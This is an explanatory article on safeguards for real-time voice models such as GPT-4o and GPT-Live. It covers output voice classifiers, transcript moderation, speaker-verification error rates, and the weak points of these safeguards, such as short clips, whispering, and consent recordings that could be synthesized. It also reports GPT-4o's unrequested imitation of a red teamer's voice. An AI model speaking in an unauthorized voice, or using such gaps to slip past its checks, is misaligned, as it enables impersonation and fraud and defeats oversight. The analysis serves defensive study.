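# Overseeing real-time voice models with speaker classifiers and transcript review

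## How speech-to-speech models work and where they can be checked

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, with no separate text step in between. The best-known examples run the voice feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT, where a user talks to a phone and a synthetic voice answers in a fraction of a second. The output carries an accent, a tone and a particular voice as well as words, and the voice may be the wrong one. Developers therefore check both the voice and the words. An output classifier, a separate model that examines what the main model generates and can block it, tests whether the voice is the approved one. A text moderation system checks a transcript of the words. Earlier voice assistants needed only the transcript check, which their design made easy.

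### From three models to one

Those earlier assistants were cascaded systems, which chain separate models together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the three models in the original ChatGPT Voice. A speech-to-text model transcribed what the user said, a large language model wrote a response, and a text-to-speech model turned the response into speech. The chain was slow. It also lost information, because the language model worked from a transcript, which doesn't record a trembling voice or a sarcastic tone.

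The chain was convenient to oversee, though, because every reply existed as finished text before any sound came out. A developer could run the same filter used for typed chat and discard a bad reply before anyone heard it. The voice was also of little concern. In a plain chain, the text-to-speech model receives a script and a preset voice but not the user's audio, so it has no user's voice to imitate.

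GPT-4o replaced the chain with a single neural network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes an autoregressive network that processes text, images and audio. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything that came before. The pieces are text tokens (short fragments of words) when the model writes and audio tokens when it speaks.

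The usual way to make audio tokens starts with an encoder, which cuts sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long. The encoder matches each slice to the closest entry in a learned catalogue of sounds and records that entry's number, or several numbers if one is too coarse. Speech becomes a long string of these numbers, or tokens, which a model can learn to continue much as it learns to continue a sentence. A decoder then turns the predicted numbers back into a sound wave. OpenAI charges by the token, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* gives the price of one of its 2026 voice models as $32 per million audio tokens in and $64 per million out. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists architecture details and latency measurements among the information OpenAI did not disclose when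 it launched its latest generation of voice models.

An audio token may represent a fraction of a vowel together with the speaker's pitch and timbre, so a text filter cannot process it. The model also doesn't need to produce a written sentence before it produces sound. Some models do supply text as well. OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-Live-1, for example, provides both a transcript of the user's speech and the text of its own response, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A cascaded system generates speech from text, so deleting the text prevents the speech. Here the text only accompanies the speech, so a filter that flags the text doesn't stop the speech unless another component cuts the audio.

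The single network also processes the user's voice and the model's voice in the same stream of data. The architecture itself does not keep them apart, so the model can start imitating the user's voice.

### How little time there is

OpenAI reports that GPT-4o responds to audio in as little as 232 milliseconds and in 320 milliseconds on average, which it compares to human response time in conversation. A person speaking at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute says less than one word in 320 milliseconds.

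A check that held back the first sound for another 320 milliseconds would double the average wait. If the model generated speech only as fast as it played, a check that needed the whole of a twenty-second answer would delay it by twenty seconds, losing the speed advantage over a cascaded system. A model that generates faster than it plays gives the check some extra time, but only as much as it is ahead. So the checks have to work on fragments while the model is still producing the rest. Fragments are poor evidence, because half a second of audio gives a classifier less information about a voice than five seconds would, and the last word of a sentence can reverse its meaning. Waiting longer makes the check more accurate, but the user hears more of any faulty output unless the system holds the audio back in the meantime.

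GPT-4o's voice feature, Advanced Voice Mode, worked in turns. The model started its answer when the user went silent, and according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, this often led it to interrupt people who had only paused. But taking turns also meant that the user's message was complete before the answer started, so a filter could judge it as a whole.

GPT-Live, the successor to Advanced Voice Mode, is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time instead of taking fixed turns. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* illustrates the difference by contrasting a telephone call with a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, the model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool, and it may say "mhmm" while the user is still speaking. A check on the input therefore has to judge a sentence that the user may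 not have finished and that the model may already be answering. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run on both inputs and outputs "as the conversation unfolds" and can interrupt a reply partway through.

GPT-Live restores part of the old checkpoint. When a question calls for a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model sends it to another model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking until the result arrives. Sample code in OpenAI's developer announcement returns that result as ordinary text, so a written draft of these answers exists before the speech. The model that writes the draft also has its own safeguards. But the voice model still produces the speech, so approving the draft doesn't determine the exact words or the voice that the user will hear.

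The designs overlap in time. Kyutai, a French laboratory, produced a full-duplex model named Moshi in 2024, and OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode the same year. OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for outside developers, in May 2026. GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version followed in ChatGPT on July 8, 2026, and GPT-Live-1 opened to developers on September 10. GPT-Live-1.1 began to reach ChatGPT users on October 15, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and developers got it on November 19, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*. OpenAI will switch off both the cascaded Standard mode and Advanced Voice Mode on December 11, 2026, according to The Geek's *OpenAI сделает GPT-Live основным голосовым режимом ChatGPT*. However, Advanced Voice Mode will remain available for live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live cannot yet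 handle, so turn-based speech will remain in use for a while.

### One request and the places to catch it

Suppose a user plays ChatGPT a voicemail from a former colleague and says, "Who is this? Now use her voice to tell my landlord I'm going to break his legs." The user is asking the model to identify a private person, imitate her and make a violent threat. OpenAI's description of GPT-4o is detailed enough to trace this request through the system.

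OpenAI applied the first safeguard during post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how an already capable model behaves. It trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people from their voices and to keep to its system voice, the approved voice chosen for the session. The system message, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation, contains a sample of that voice. Every model answer in the post-training audio uses the voice in the sample, so the model learns to reply in it. OpenAI also meant the refusals it had taught the model in text to carry over to speech. If all of this works, the model declines the whole request and the later checks have no bad output to stop. Training is the only safeguard that addresses all three problems, but it only changes what the model tends to do and cannot stop a bad output that the model produces anyway.

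The next place to check is the input transcript. The system converts the user's audio to text, runs OpenAI's existing moderation model on it, and blocks the reply if the text contains violent or erotic language. The threat to the landlord would likely be blocked. OpenAI has this rule because violent or erotic speech may be more evocative, or more harmful, than the same words in text. The transcript also contains the words "use her voice", and a developer could write a filter for such phrases, but an input filter can't detect whether the model then used her voice.

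While the model speaks, a standalone classifier compares the output voice with the chosen system voice, and the system blocks the output if the two don't match. This check guards against unauthorized voice generation, meaning output in any voice other than the approved one, whether or not a user asked for it. OpenAI's main worries are fraud by impersonation and the spread of false information. Of the five checks, only this one could catch an imitation nobody requested, because both transcripts could look normal. OpenAI built separate filters at this stage to block music for copyright reasons. The voice classifier doesn't assess content, so a threat spoken in the approved voice passes this check.

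The system also transcribes the model's speech and runs the moderation model again on that transcript, this time blocking certain high-severity categories. This check covers disallowed content in general, such as spoken instructions for a crime, and matters most when a harmless-sounding question draws a harmful answer. A cascaded system produces text before speech, but here the transcript can be made only after the model has generated the spoken words.

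Account review comes last, after a conversation or across many of them. OpenAI's usage policies forbid deceiving people and getting around safeguards, and the company monitors use and acts against violators. For GPT-Live, OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement it uses for text, both to find abusers and to measure how common each problem is. One grotesque request about a landlord may be a bad joke, but forty requests in a week, each with a different voicemail, look like a fraud business. Account review can tell the two apart, which no check on a single reply can do, although it comes too late to protect the first victim.

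Since July 31, 2026, OpenAI has put a SynthID watermark, an inaudible signal that software can detect, into supported GPT-Live audio. A public tool lets people test a suspicious file for the watermark, so these recordings can also be checked after they leave the app.

### Counting a check's mistakes

Every one of these automatic checks makes two kinds of mistake: it misses violations, and it flags speech that was fine. Three measures describe how often. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were real violations. Recall is the share of real violations that the check flagged. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flagged. Take an invented voice classifier and 10,000 clips, 100 of which are in the wrong voice:

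| | Wrong voice | Approved voice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 198 | 296 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,702 | 9,704 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 98 out of 100, or 98%. The false alarm rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is 98 out of 296, or about 33%, so about two out of three alarms are false, because acceptable clips are so much more common than unacceptable ones.

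In a test with 100 clips of each kind, the same classifier flags 98 wrong voices and 2 approved ones. Its precision is now 98%, though the classifier hasn't changed. Precision depends on the mix of cases in the test, while recall and the false alarm rate do not, as long as the clips of each kind are similar from test to test. OpenAI reports precision and recall for GPT-4o's voice classifier, but without knowing the mix in the test set, a reader can't use that precision to work out what share of the interruptions in real use are false alarms. Real use presumably involves a much smaller share of wrong voices than a test set does.

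A false alarm rate also means different things per verdict and per conversation. A classifier that issues a verdict every second issues 600 in a ten-minute conversation. If each verdict had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%, and nearly half of all innocent conversations would be cut off. Real errors probably cluster, because a language or recording condition that causes one error is likely to cause more, so the false alarms would fall mostly on a few users and spare many others. OpenAI gives its figures for GPT-4o per conversation, so they should already include this accumulation of errors, at least for conversations about as long as the ones it tested.

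## When a model speaks in a voice it was not given

Counting a voice classifier's mistakes requires first deciding which voices are unauthorized. OpenAI made GPT-4o's preset voices with voice actors, and it treats any voice except the one chosen for the session as unauthorized. This rule applies no matter whose voice the model uses or why, so it covers several quite different events.

The obvious case is a user asking the model to clone a voice. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads a clip of somebody speaking and asks GPT-4o to deliver a speech in that person's voice, perhaps for a fraud. The model can refuse this kind of cloning because the user has to ask for it.

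In unprompted imitation, the model starts speaking in the voice of the person it is talking to without being asked. The immediate harm is small, since that person is usually the only listener and knows what they did and didn't say. But if the model can do this by accident, an attacker may find a way to trigger it.

The model may also switch to another approved voice. The actor behind that voice agreed to its use in ChatGPT, but OpenAI still counts the switch as a violation. Its tests of the classifier included clips in its other system voices.

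Gradual drift is the hardest case to define. An answer starts in the right voice and moves away from it a little at a time. OpenAI does not report drift in GPT-4o, but there is a theoretical reason to expect it, since the model continues from its own earlier output, including any small errors. OpenAI reports that its system catches every "meaningful" deviation from the system voice, but it hasn't published how far a voice can move before the deviation counts as meaningful. That threshold determines whether drift is a violation at all, though it hardly matters for a sudden switch from one speaker to another.

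### The "No!" recording

The best-known case is a short recording that OpenAI published in August 2024 with the web version of the GPT-4o system card. It comes from a session with a red teamer, a tester who looks for harmful behaviour. According to the caption, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* describes a sudden shift mid-answer from a male voice to an imitation of the user's.

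OpenAI said it had seen "rare instances" of such imitation during testing and described them as unintentional. In a footnote, it linked some of them to short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as those the app picks up when somebody coughs or uses it hands-free in a noisy car. It added that real-time audio involves more turns than typed chat and that more of those turns are cut off or malformed. OpenAI did not give a rate, explain why a cough should lead to an imitation, or say what audio the model had received just before "No!". The PDF version of the card mentions the rare instances but omits the recording and the footnote.

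Some commentators suggested a cause for the outburst. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) reported that it was not a response to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) and seemed related to background noise in the input. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* stated more definitely that a noisy input had triggered the mimicry. Both may be right, but OpenAI found a correlation with noise in some instances and didn't tie this recording to it. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* described the same recording without offering a cause, and the published evidence didn't establish one.

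The programmer Simon Willison (2024) was too generous in calling the imitation a "now fixed" bug, because OpenAI wrote in the same document that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model". OpenAI relied on the output classifier to end the conversation when the imitation occurred. Willison also inferred that the underlying model can produce almost any voice. One recording can't prove that, but research on speech synthesis makes it plausible.

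### Why a model can copy the person talking to it

Engineers had already built systems designed to copy voices. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented VALL-E, a Microsoft system that reads text aloud in the voice of someone who was not in its training data. It is called "zero-shot" because it needs a three-second recording of that person but no retraining.

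VALL-E's audio tokens cover 75 slices of speech a second, with eight codes to a slice and 1,024 possible values for each code. Ten seconds of speech becomes 750 × 8 = 6,000 codes. The first code in each slice carries the most information, including much of what identifies the speaker, and the other seven add finer detail. One model predicts the first codes in order, and a second model fills in the rest. The first model's task is

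p(c | x, r) = ∏ₜ p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, r, x)

where x is the text, written as speech sounds, r is the series of codes from the three-second recording, and cₜ is the code for slice t of the new speech. Each code therefore depends on the text, on the recording and on all the codes generated so far.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by about 7,000 speakers, cut into clips of 10 to 20 seconds. For each clip, the model learned to predict the next code from the earlier ones. They did not mark where a sample ended and the speech to produce began, so any opening stretch of audio works as a sample for whatever follows. The speaker rarely changes within a clip, so the best prediction is nearly always more of the same voice. To clone a person's voice, the system puts their recording r at the start and has the model continue from it.

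The researchers then removed the recording from the first model's input to see how much the voice depended on it. The words stayed as clear as before, with the word error rate (the share of words in the output that a speech recogniser got wrong) still at 5.9%. But the voice was largely lost. Speaker similarity, which a separate model scored from −1 to 1, fell from 0.585 to 0.236. Two genuine recordings of one person averaged 0.754.

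In a test with 108 speakers, the similarity between VALL-E's output and the speaker's voice rose from 0.382 with a three-second sample to 0.484 with a ten-second sample. VALL-E also reproduced the emotion in the sample and the echo of the room. Wang and colleagues warned that people could use such a system to impersonate a specific speaker or fool voice identification.

*Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes predicting audio tokens as a popular way to synthesize speech and credits VALL-E as the pioneer. VALL-E's successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), is also prompted with a speech sample, and its title claims parity with human speech.

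The following explanation of GPT-4o's behavior is inference, because OpenAI has published no full causal account. GPT-4o is also autoregressive, so it generates speech by continuing a sequence. During a conversation, that sequence contains a sample of the system voice, the model's earlier answers and everything the user has said aloud. After a few minutes, the user has probably supplied far more than ten seconds of speech. The model therefore has at least two voices it could continue at the start of each answer, and it must determine from context that the assistant speaks next.

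A normal question makes that easy because the user finishes a sentence, the turn ends and an answer is due. A turn that consists of a cough or half a second of road noise gives the model far fewer cues. The model may then produce what the user would plausibly say next, in the user's voice. Text models can make the same error when they continue past the end of their answer and write the user's next message. If this explanation is right, the red teamer heard a prediction of what they would say next, and "No!" does sound more like an objection from a user than a reply from an assistant. The explanation fits OpenAI's footnote about short and malformed turns, but other explanations fit it too.

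Chance could also play a part. VALL-E picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so it reads the same sentence differently each time. If GPT-4o does something similar, an unlikely token will occasionally shift the output towards the user's voice. Once those sounds are in the sequence, more of the same voice becomes likelier. That would explain why the imitation is rare, starts abruptly and continues once it has begun. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by comparing how often imitation follows a broken turn with how often it follows a complete one, but it has not published such a comparison.

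Direct speech-to-speech generation doesn't have to copy voices. Wang and colleagues also tested GSLM, an older speech-to-speech system whose tokens discard the speaker's identity, and it scored only 0.126 for speaker similarity. A model can copy a voice from its context only if its tokens encode that voice. GPT-4o's tokens evidently do, and OpenAI relies on this to set the system voice from a sample in the same context.

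Full-duplex models may be less prone to confusing their own turn with the user's. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that Moshi, Kyutai's 2024 model, handles its own speech and the user's in parallel streams. This separation always identifies which sounds are the model's own, so a garbled turn is less likely to make it confuse the two speakers, though it could still copy the user's voice. OpenAI describes GPT-Live-1 as a single model that reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together, which is too general to show whether it separates the two in the same way.

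### Teaching the model which voice is its own

OpenAI's training safeguard consists of post-training examples in which every answer matches the voice sample in the system message. It uses the model's ability to copy a voice instead of removing that ability. OpenAI also used a diverse set of user voices in post-training, mainly so that the model would serve people with different accents equally well. This should also teach the model which voice in its context to continue, because the user's voice varies across examples while the answer always matches the sample.

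Training is weakest in situations that its examples leave out. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the examples included coughs, road noise and half-finished turns, the conditions it later linked to imitation. Even a model that has learned to follow one voice sample very reliably can still follow another recording in its context, because training only changes probabilities.

Other developers set the voice differently. Moshi comes in two fine-tuned versions, one with a male voice and one with a female voice. Its developer trains the voice into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the model needs no voice sample, but each new voice requires another round of training. *Voila* (2025) describes a family of research models for spoken conversation that let users customize a voice with text instructions or audio samples. Copying a voice from a recording is an advertised feature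 of such a model, so a voice can count as unauthorized only after whoever runs the model has listed the permitted voices.

OpenAI kept its list of voices when it replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live. It remastered ChatGPT's nine voices for the new model, which it describes as "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation". According to the GPT-Live system card, red teamers found the model's handling of voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default". The card includes no figures on how often the model keeps to the voice it was given.

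### Impressions, lookalikes and translation

If a user asks for a bedtime story with a growling pirate in it and the system voice growls, most people would call that the same voice putting on an act. A human impressionist is limited by their own throat, but nothing physical stops a model's impression from becoming a complete change of speaker. The definition therefore needs a cut-off between an impression and a new speaker, and OpenAI hasn't published one.

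OpenAI doesn't treat all mimicry as abuse. Its developer guide *Text to speech* lists "Impressions" next to accent and whispering among the things a developer can prompt one of its speech models to do. But its guide to custom voices forbids developers to request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character when they describe a new voice. It makes sense to draw the line where a listener would believe that somebody else is speaking. By that standard, a pirate impression is acceptable, but an imitation of a senator that could fool the senator's own staff is not, even if the model started from an approved voice.

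The dispute over "Sky" showed another gap in the definition. ChatGPT had offered the Sky voice since 2023, when it still used a cascaded system. After OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, many listeners thought that Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said that she had turned down an offer to voice ChatGPT and was shocked by the likeness. OpenAI replied that a different actor had recorded Sky in her own natural voice and that it had not intended a resemblance, but it withdrew the voice. Almost a year later, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's new voice AI models gpt-4o-transcribe let you add speech* still opened with the dispute.

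Under OpenAI's definition, Sky was never unauthorized. It was on the approved list, and a session that used it played the voice the user had chosen. A perfect classifier would have passed every word, because it checks only whether the output matches the approved voice, not whether that voice resembles someone else's. The problem also did not depend on speech-to-speech models. A developer has to deal with resemblance when it chooses the voices, and decide whose objection counts when two people sound alike and only one of them is famous. On OpenAI's account of events, it would be hard on the actor who recorded Sky if she could not license her own voice because a better-known person sounds similar.

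A patient who speaks Spanish to a doctor through an interpreting app might want the English to come out in her own voice. She consents and nobody is deceived, but a model with a preset system voice would still commit a violation by imitating her, and from the outside it would look just like the imitation in the "No!" recording. OpenAI advertises live translation with GPT-Live but doesn't mention keeping the speaker's voice, and in ChatGPT the predefined voices would rule it out. Microsoft's "personal voice", part of its Azure cloud service, is close to what the patient wants. It replicates a user's own voice from a short speech sample, and Microsoft restricts access to customers who meet its eligibility and usage criteria. The two products could produce identical audio that is authorized in one and forbidden in the other, so only a record of permission can distinguish them.

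### Voices that customers record or describe

OpenAI began building such records into GPT-Live in 2026. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers on September 10, it offered them more ready-made voices and invited those who wanted a custom voice to ask its sales team about eligibility. By late October, its guide also covered "prompt-to-voice", which creates a voice from a written description.

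| | Voice from a recording | Voice from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create one | Customers that OpenAI approves | Any API customer |
| What the customer supplies | A consent recording and a sample | A text description |
| Limit per organization | 20 voices | 100 voices |
| Where it works | GPT-Live and OpenAI's other speech interfaces | GPT-Live only |

To create a voice from a recording, the voice actor must first record their consent by reading a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, which states that they own the voice and agree to let OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. The upload fails if the actor departs from the script at all. The customer then uploads a sample of at most 60 seconds, which for GPT-Live must contain at least five seconds of speech. OpenAI rejects the sample if the speaker is not the person in the consent recording. The same consent recording can be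 used for several attempts at creating a voice from that actor.

This procedure stops someone from cloning a celebrity's voice by uploading a clip, because the celebrity never read the consent sentence. It is weaker against someone with another cloning tool, who could synthesize both the consent sentence and the sample in the stolen voice so that they match. Customer approval is the main barrier to that, which is probably why OpenAI makes customers go through its sales team. The consent sentence also covers only the creation of the voice. Contracts and OpenAI's usage policies determine what the customer may have the voice say afterwards. OpenAI's guide mentions revoked voices, which stop working, but doesn't explain who can revoke one.

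A voice created from a written description has no owner to ask for permission. The developer writes something like "a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch", perhaps adding an accent, an apparent age or a degree of hoarseness, and the service creates a voice to fit. OpenAI's *Create voice*, the technical reference for this step, notes that the reply contains no preview audio, so the developer has to run the voice to hear it. OpenAI bans children's voices and impersonation, and it requires developers to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated and to leave any watermark in place. It also warns that another customer may end up with a similar voice.

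Within a session, the meaning of "authorized" has changed little. The developer picks one voice at the start and has to open a new session to change it, and any other voice is still wrong. But approval used to mean that OpenAI had hired an actor and put the resulting voice on a short list. Now it can mean that a stranger read a consent sentence to a customer, or that a customer typed a paragraph. A switch between approved voices is also more serious now. If a bank's assistant drifted into the voice that an actor had recorded for a different company, it would be using her voice for a business she never agreed to represent.

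The approved voice has also become harder to specify. OpenAI advises developers to repeat the voice's original description in the session's instructions, and to state the accent there when they use a recorded voice. (GPT-Live-1 supports recorded voices only with English accents, so for the patient who wanted an interpreter, it could at best reproduce her voice in English.) Because the instructions help shape the sound, two sessions with the same saved voice may differ, and any check on the output has to allow for that variation without accepting a new speaker.

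Generating voices from descriptions also makes the Sky problem easier to reproduce. A filter can reject a prompt that names Scarlett Johansson, but it can't easily reject one that asks for the low, slightly husky voice of an American woman in her thirties, because that description fits many other people. A developer could generate a hundred such voices and keep the one that sounds most like Johansson. A classifier that compared the output with that saved voice would then find a perfect match.

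## Recognising the approved voice: speaker verification on model output

The standard technique for checking a model's voice against a saved one is speaker verification, which measures how alike two pieces of speech are to decide whether they come from the same voice. Here, it would compare a reference recording of the system voice with something the model has just said. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4o's voice classifier, so it may work differently. But research on speaker verification shows where such a check is likely to fail, which helps in judging the scores that OpenAI did publish.

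### From a sound wave to a similarity score

Verification starts by turning a recording into audio features, numbers that describe how much energy the sound has at low and high frequencies. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) presented a verification network that many later studies use as a baseline. The network takes 80 of these numbers for each 25-millisecond window of audio, and a new window starts every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech gives about 100 sets of 80 numbers.

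A neural network then reduces the whole series to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents a voice, so that similar voices lie close together. The list must be the same length for every clip so that the system can compare them. Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018), in *X-Vectors*, achieved this with a pooling step. The early layers of their network process a few neighbouring windows at a time and produce 1,500 measurements for each moment. The pooling step computes the mean and standard deviation of each measurement over the whole clip, which always gives 3,000 numbers, and another layer condenses those to 512. The researchers called the result an x-vector.

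They didn't train the network to compare voices directly. They trained it to determine which of several thousand people was speaking in a clip of about three seconds. A network can only do this well if it represents what differs between people and ignores what varies within one person's speech, such as the words. After training, they discarded the layers that name the speaker and kept the embedding. It also separates people who were not in the training data, so a developer can add a new voice without retraining the network. (The same embeddings could identify users, but checking a synthetic voice doesn't require that.)

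ECAPA-TDNN changes the pooling step. Some moments in a clip reveal more about the speaker than others, and the useful moments for one measurement may be vowels while those for another are consonants. The network therefore learns a weight for each measurement at each moment:

μ_c = Σₜ α_{t,c} h_{t,c}

σ_c = √(Σₜ α_{t,c} h_{t,c}² − μ_c²)

Here h_{t,c} is the value of measurement c at time t, and α_{t,c} is its weight. The weights for each measurement add up to 1 over the clip, so equal weights would give the ordinary mean and standard deviation. The final embedding has 192 numbers.

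The last step compares two embeddings. The most common way, according to *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), is to use the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For an invented example with three numbers instead of 192, suppose the reference recording of the system voice has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the developer blocks any output that scores below a threshold of 0.7. All the embeddings in the example have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products.

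| Voice in the output | Embedding | Similarity to the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System voice | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96 | Passes |
| User's voice | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36 | Blocked |

### Where to put the threshold

A threshold of 0.97 would block the system voice in this example, and a threshold of 0.3 would let the user's voice through. In real use, scores for the right and wrong voices overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Raising the threshold catches more wrong voices but blocks more clips of the right one.

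Researchers usually summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of different-voice pairs that pass equals the share of same-voice pairs that fail. Desplanques and colleagues reached 0.87% on VoxCeleb1, a standard set of celebrity recordings. For a check on a model's output, that would mean a recall of 99.13% and a false alarm rate of 0.87%. A developer more worried about impersonation than interruptions would set a higher threshold.

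A threshold that suits one network may be wrong for another. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) reports thresholds for two networks, each set to accept 2% of impostors. The threshold was 0.4752 for an ECAPA network and 0.6131 for a newer one called ReDimNet2, so a score of 0.55 would pass only with the ECAPA network.

The error rate also falls when the training data include the conditions in which the network will be used. When Snyder and colleagues supplemented their training recordings with copies containing noise, music, chatter or echo, the equal error rate on speech from online videos fell from 9.40% to 6.00%. Adding celebrity recordings to the training data reduced it to 4.16%.

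### Short clips, whispers and synthetic speech

Equal error rates near 1% usually come from recordings of fairly ordinary speech that last several seconds. A check that runs while a model is talking may have only a second of audio, and the model may be whispering or acting out a scene.

Several recent studies measured how much clip length, whispering and emotion affect speaker verification. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a five-second reference with a one-second test clip, and *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) compared results at three seconds and one second. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (Golębiowska and Syga, 2026) paired normal references with whispered test clips from 36 English speakers. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) paired neutral speech with acted emotional speech.

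| Change in the speech | Network | Equal error rate before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length clips to a 1-second test clip | ECAPA-TDNN | 1.08% | 4.84% | Jung and colleagues |
| 3 seconds to 1 second | Standard baseline | 2.4% | 18.4% | *Beyond Short Segments* |
| Normal to whispered test clip | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.41% | 10.49% | Golębiowska and Syga |
| Normal to whispered test clip | ReDimNet-B6 | 0.12% | 6.77% | Golębiowska and Syga |
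| Neutral to fearful test clip | Average of 12 | 8.3% | 25.6% | Kamel and colleagues |

The two short-clip studies' error rates on one-second clips differ by a factor of almost four, so length alone doesn't determine the error rate. Training explains some of the variation. In *Beyond Short Segments*, retraining on short clips reduced the error rate from 18.4% to 10.3%, and adding a technique that compensates for missing information with an archive of stored vectors reduced it to 8.3%. Jung and colleagues reduced theirs from 4.84% to 3.66% by training part of the embedding on short clips. A developer that trains its classifier on short clips should therefore do better than one that uses a network designed for longer recordings.

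Speaker verification can become very unreliable on less than one second of speech. In *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, Gautam (2026) inserted a second person's speech into the silences of 400 real customer calls and tested five networks on short fragments. The best four had equal error rates between 28.7% and 29.8%. On live calls, the best network had an equal error rate of 30.6%, but ECAPA-TDNN, which had scored 29.8% on the constructed calls, got 51.3%, no better than chance. Cutting the live fragments to 700 milliseconds raised the error rates of the networks that still worked by another 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

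These figures don't predict how well a check on a model's own output would work. Gautam's callers used many kinds of phone over imperfect lines, whereas a developer can check the model's audio before it passes through any microphone or phone line, and can generate as much reference speech as it wants. The failure of ECAPA-TDNN is more relevant, because a developer's internal test could mislead in the same way as the test on constructed calls. Those calls used real recordings, but ECAPA-TDNN's results on them did not predict its results on live calls.

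Whispering is a realistic problem because developers can prompt some speech models to do it. A classifier that has only a normal-speech reference may classify the system voice as a different speaker when it whispers. Golębiowska and Syga found that ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate was only 2.77% when both clips were whispered, so storing a whispered reference beside the normal one would probably remove most of the problem. The developer could do the same for shouting or crying. But each extra reference gives a wrong voice another chance to match, so the developer would have to retest the whole set.

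The figures for fearful speech are weaker evidence. Five of the 12 networks behind that average were not trained to tell speakers apart, and Kamel and colleagues warn that they could not verify that the compared trials matched or that every network was labelled correctly. Even when the reference and test clip were both fearful, the average error was 19.1%. The result makes it plausible that strong emotion causes mistakes, but it doesn't show how often a good classifier would make them on a synthetic voice.

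Researchers already use cosine similarity on synthetic speech, usually to measure how closely a cloning system has copied someone. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) notes that the raw scores are difficult to interpret because their range differs between networks. A score of 0.6 means little until a researcher knows how genuine recordings of the same person score against each other. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports that little research has examined how a network's verification performance relates to what human listeners perceive. This gap matters because impersonation works by deceiving listeners. A classifier could pass an output that a listener would take for somebody else, or end a conversation in which the user noticed no change.

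### The scores for GPT-4o's classifier

OpenAI reports a precision of 0.96 for conversations in English and 0.95 for those in other languages, with a recall of 1.0 in both. In the test, the classifier missed no deviations, and 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false. OpenAI says the test samples included speech generated in other system voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and "an assortment of human samples". It does not describe the clips of the correct voice, which are the only ones that can cause false alarms, or say how many samples of any kind it used.

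OpenAI may have used speaker embeddings, or it may have trained a classifier to recognise GPT-4o's few preset voices. Such a classifier could be more accurate than a general network, but each new voice requires more training. Now that customers can create their own voices for GPT-Live, comparing embeddings would be more practical, since a new voice needs only a reference. The GPT-Live System Card gives neither a design nor scores for a voice classifier, so it doesn't show which method OpenAI uses.

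In a footnote to the non-English scores, OpenAI also acknowledges that its safeguards may be too strict when a conversation is not in English. It says they disconnect more conversations "than may be necessary" and calls this a product quality and usability issue. Precision is 0.95 outside English and 0.96 in English, which means 5.3 false alarms rather than 4.2 for every 100 deviations caught. If the two test sets had the same mix of clips, the false alarm rate outside English would be about a quarter higher. The non-English score also pools every language except English, so the result for one of them could be much worse.

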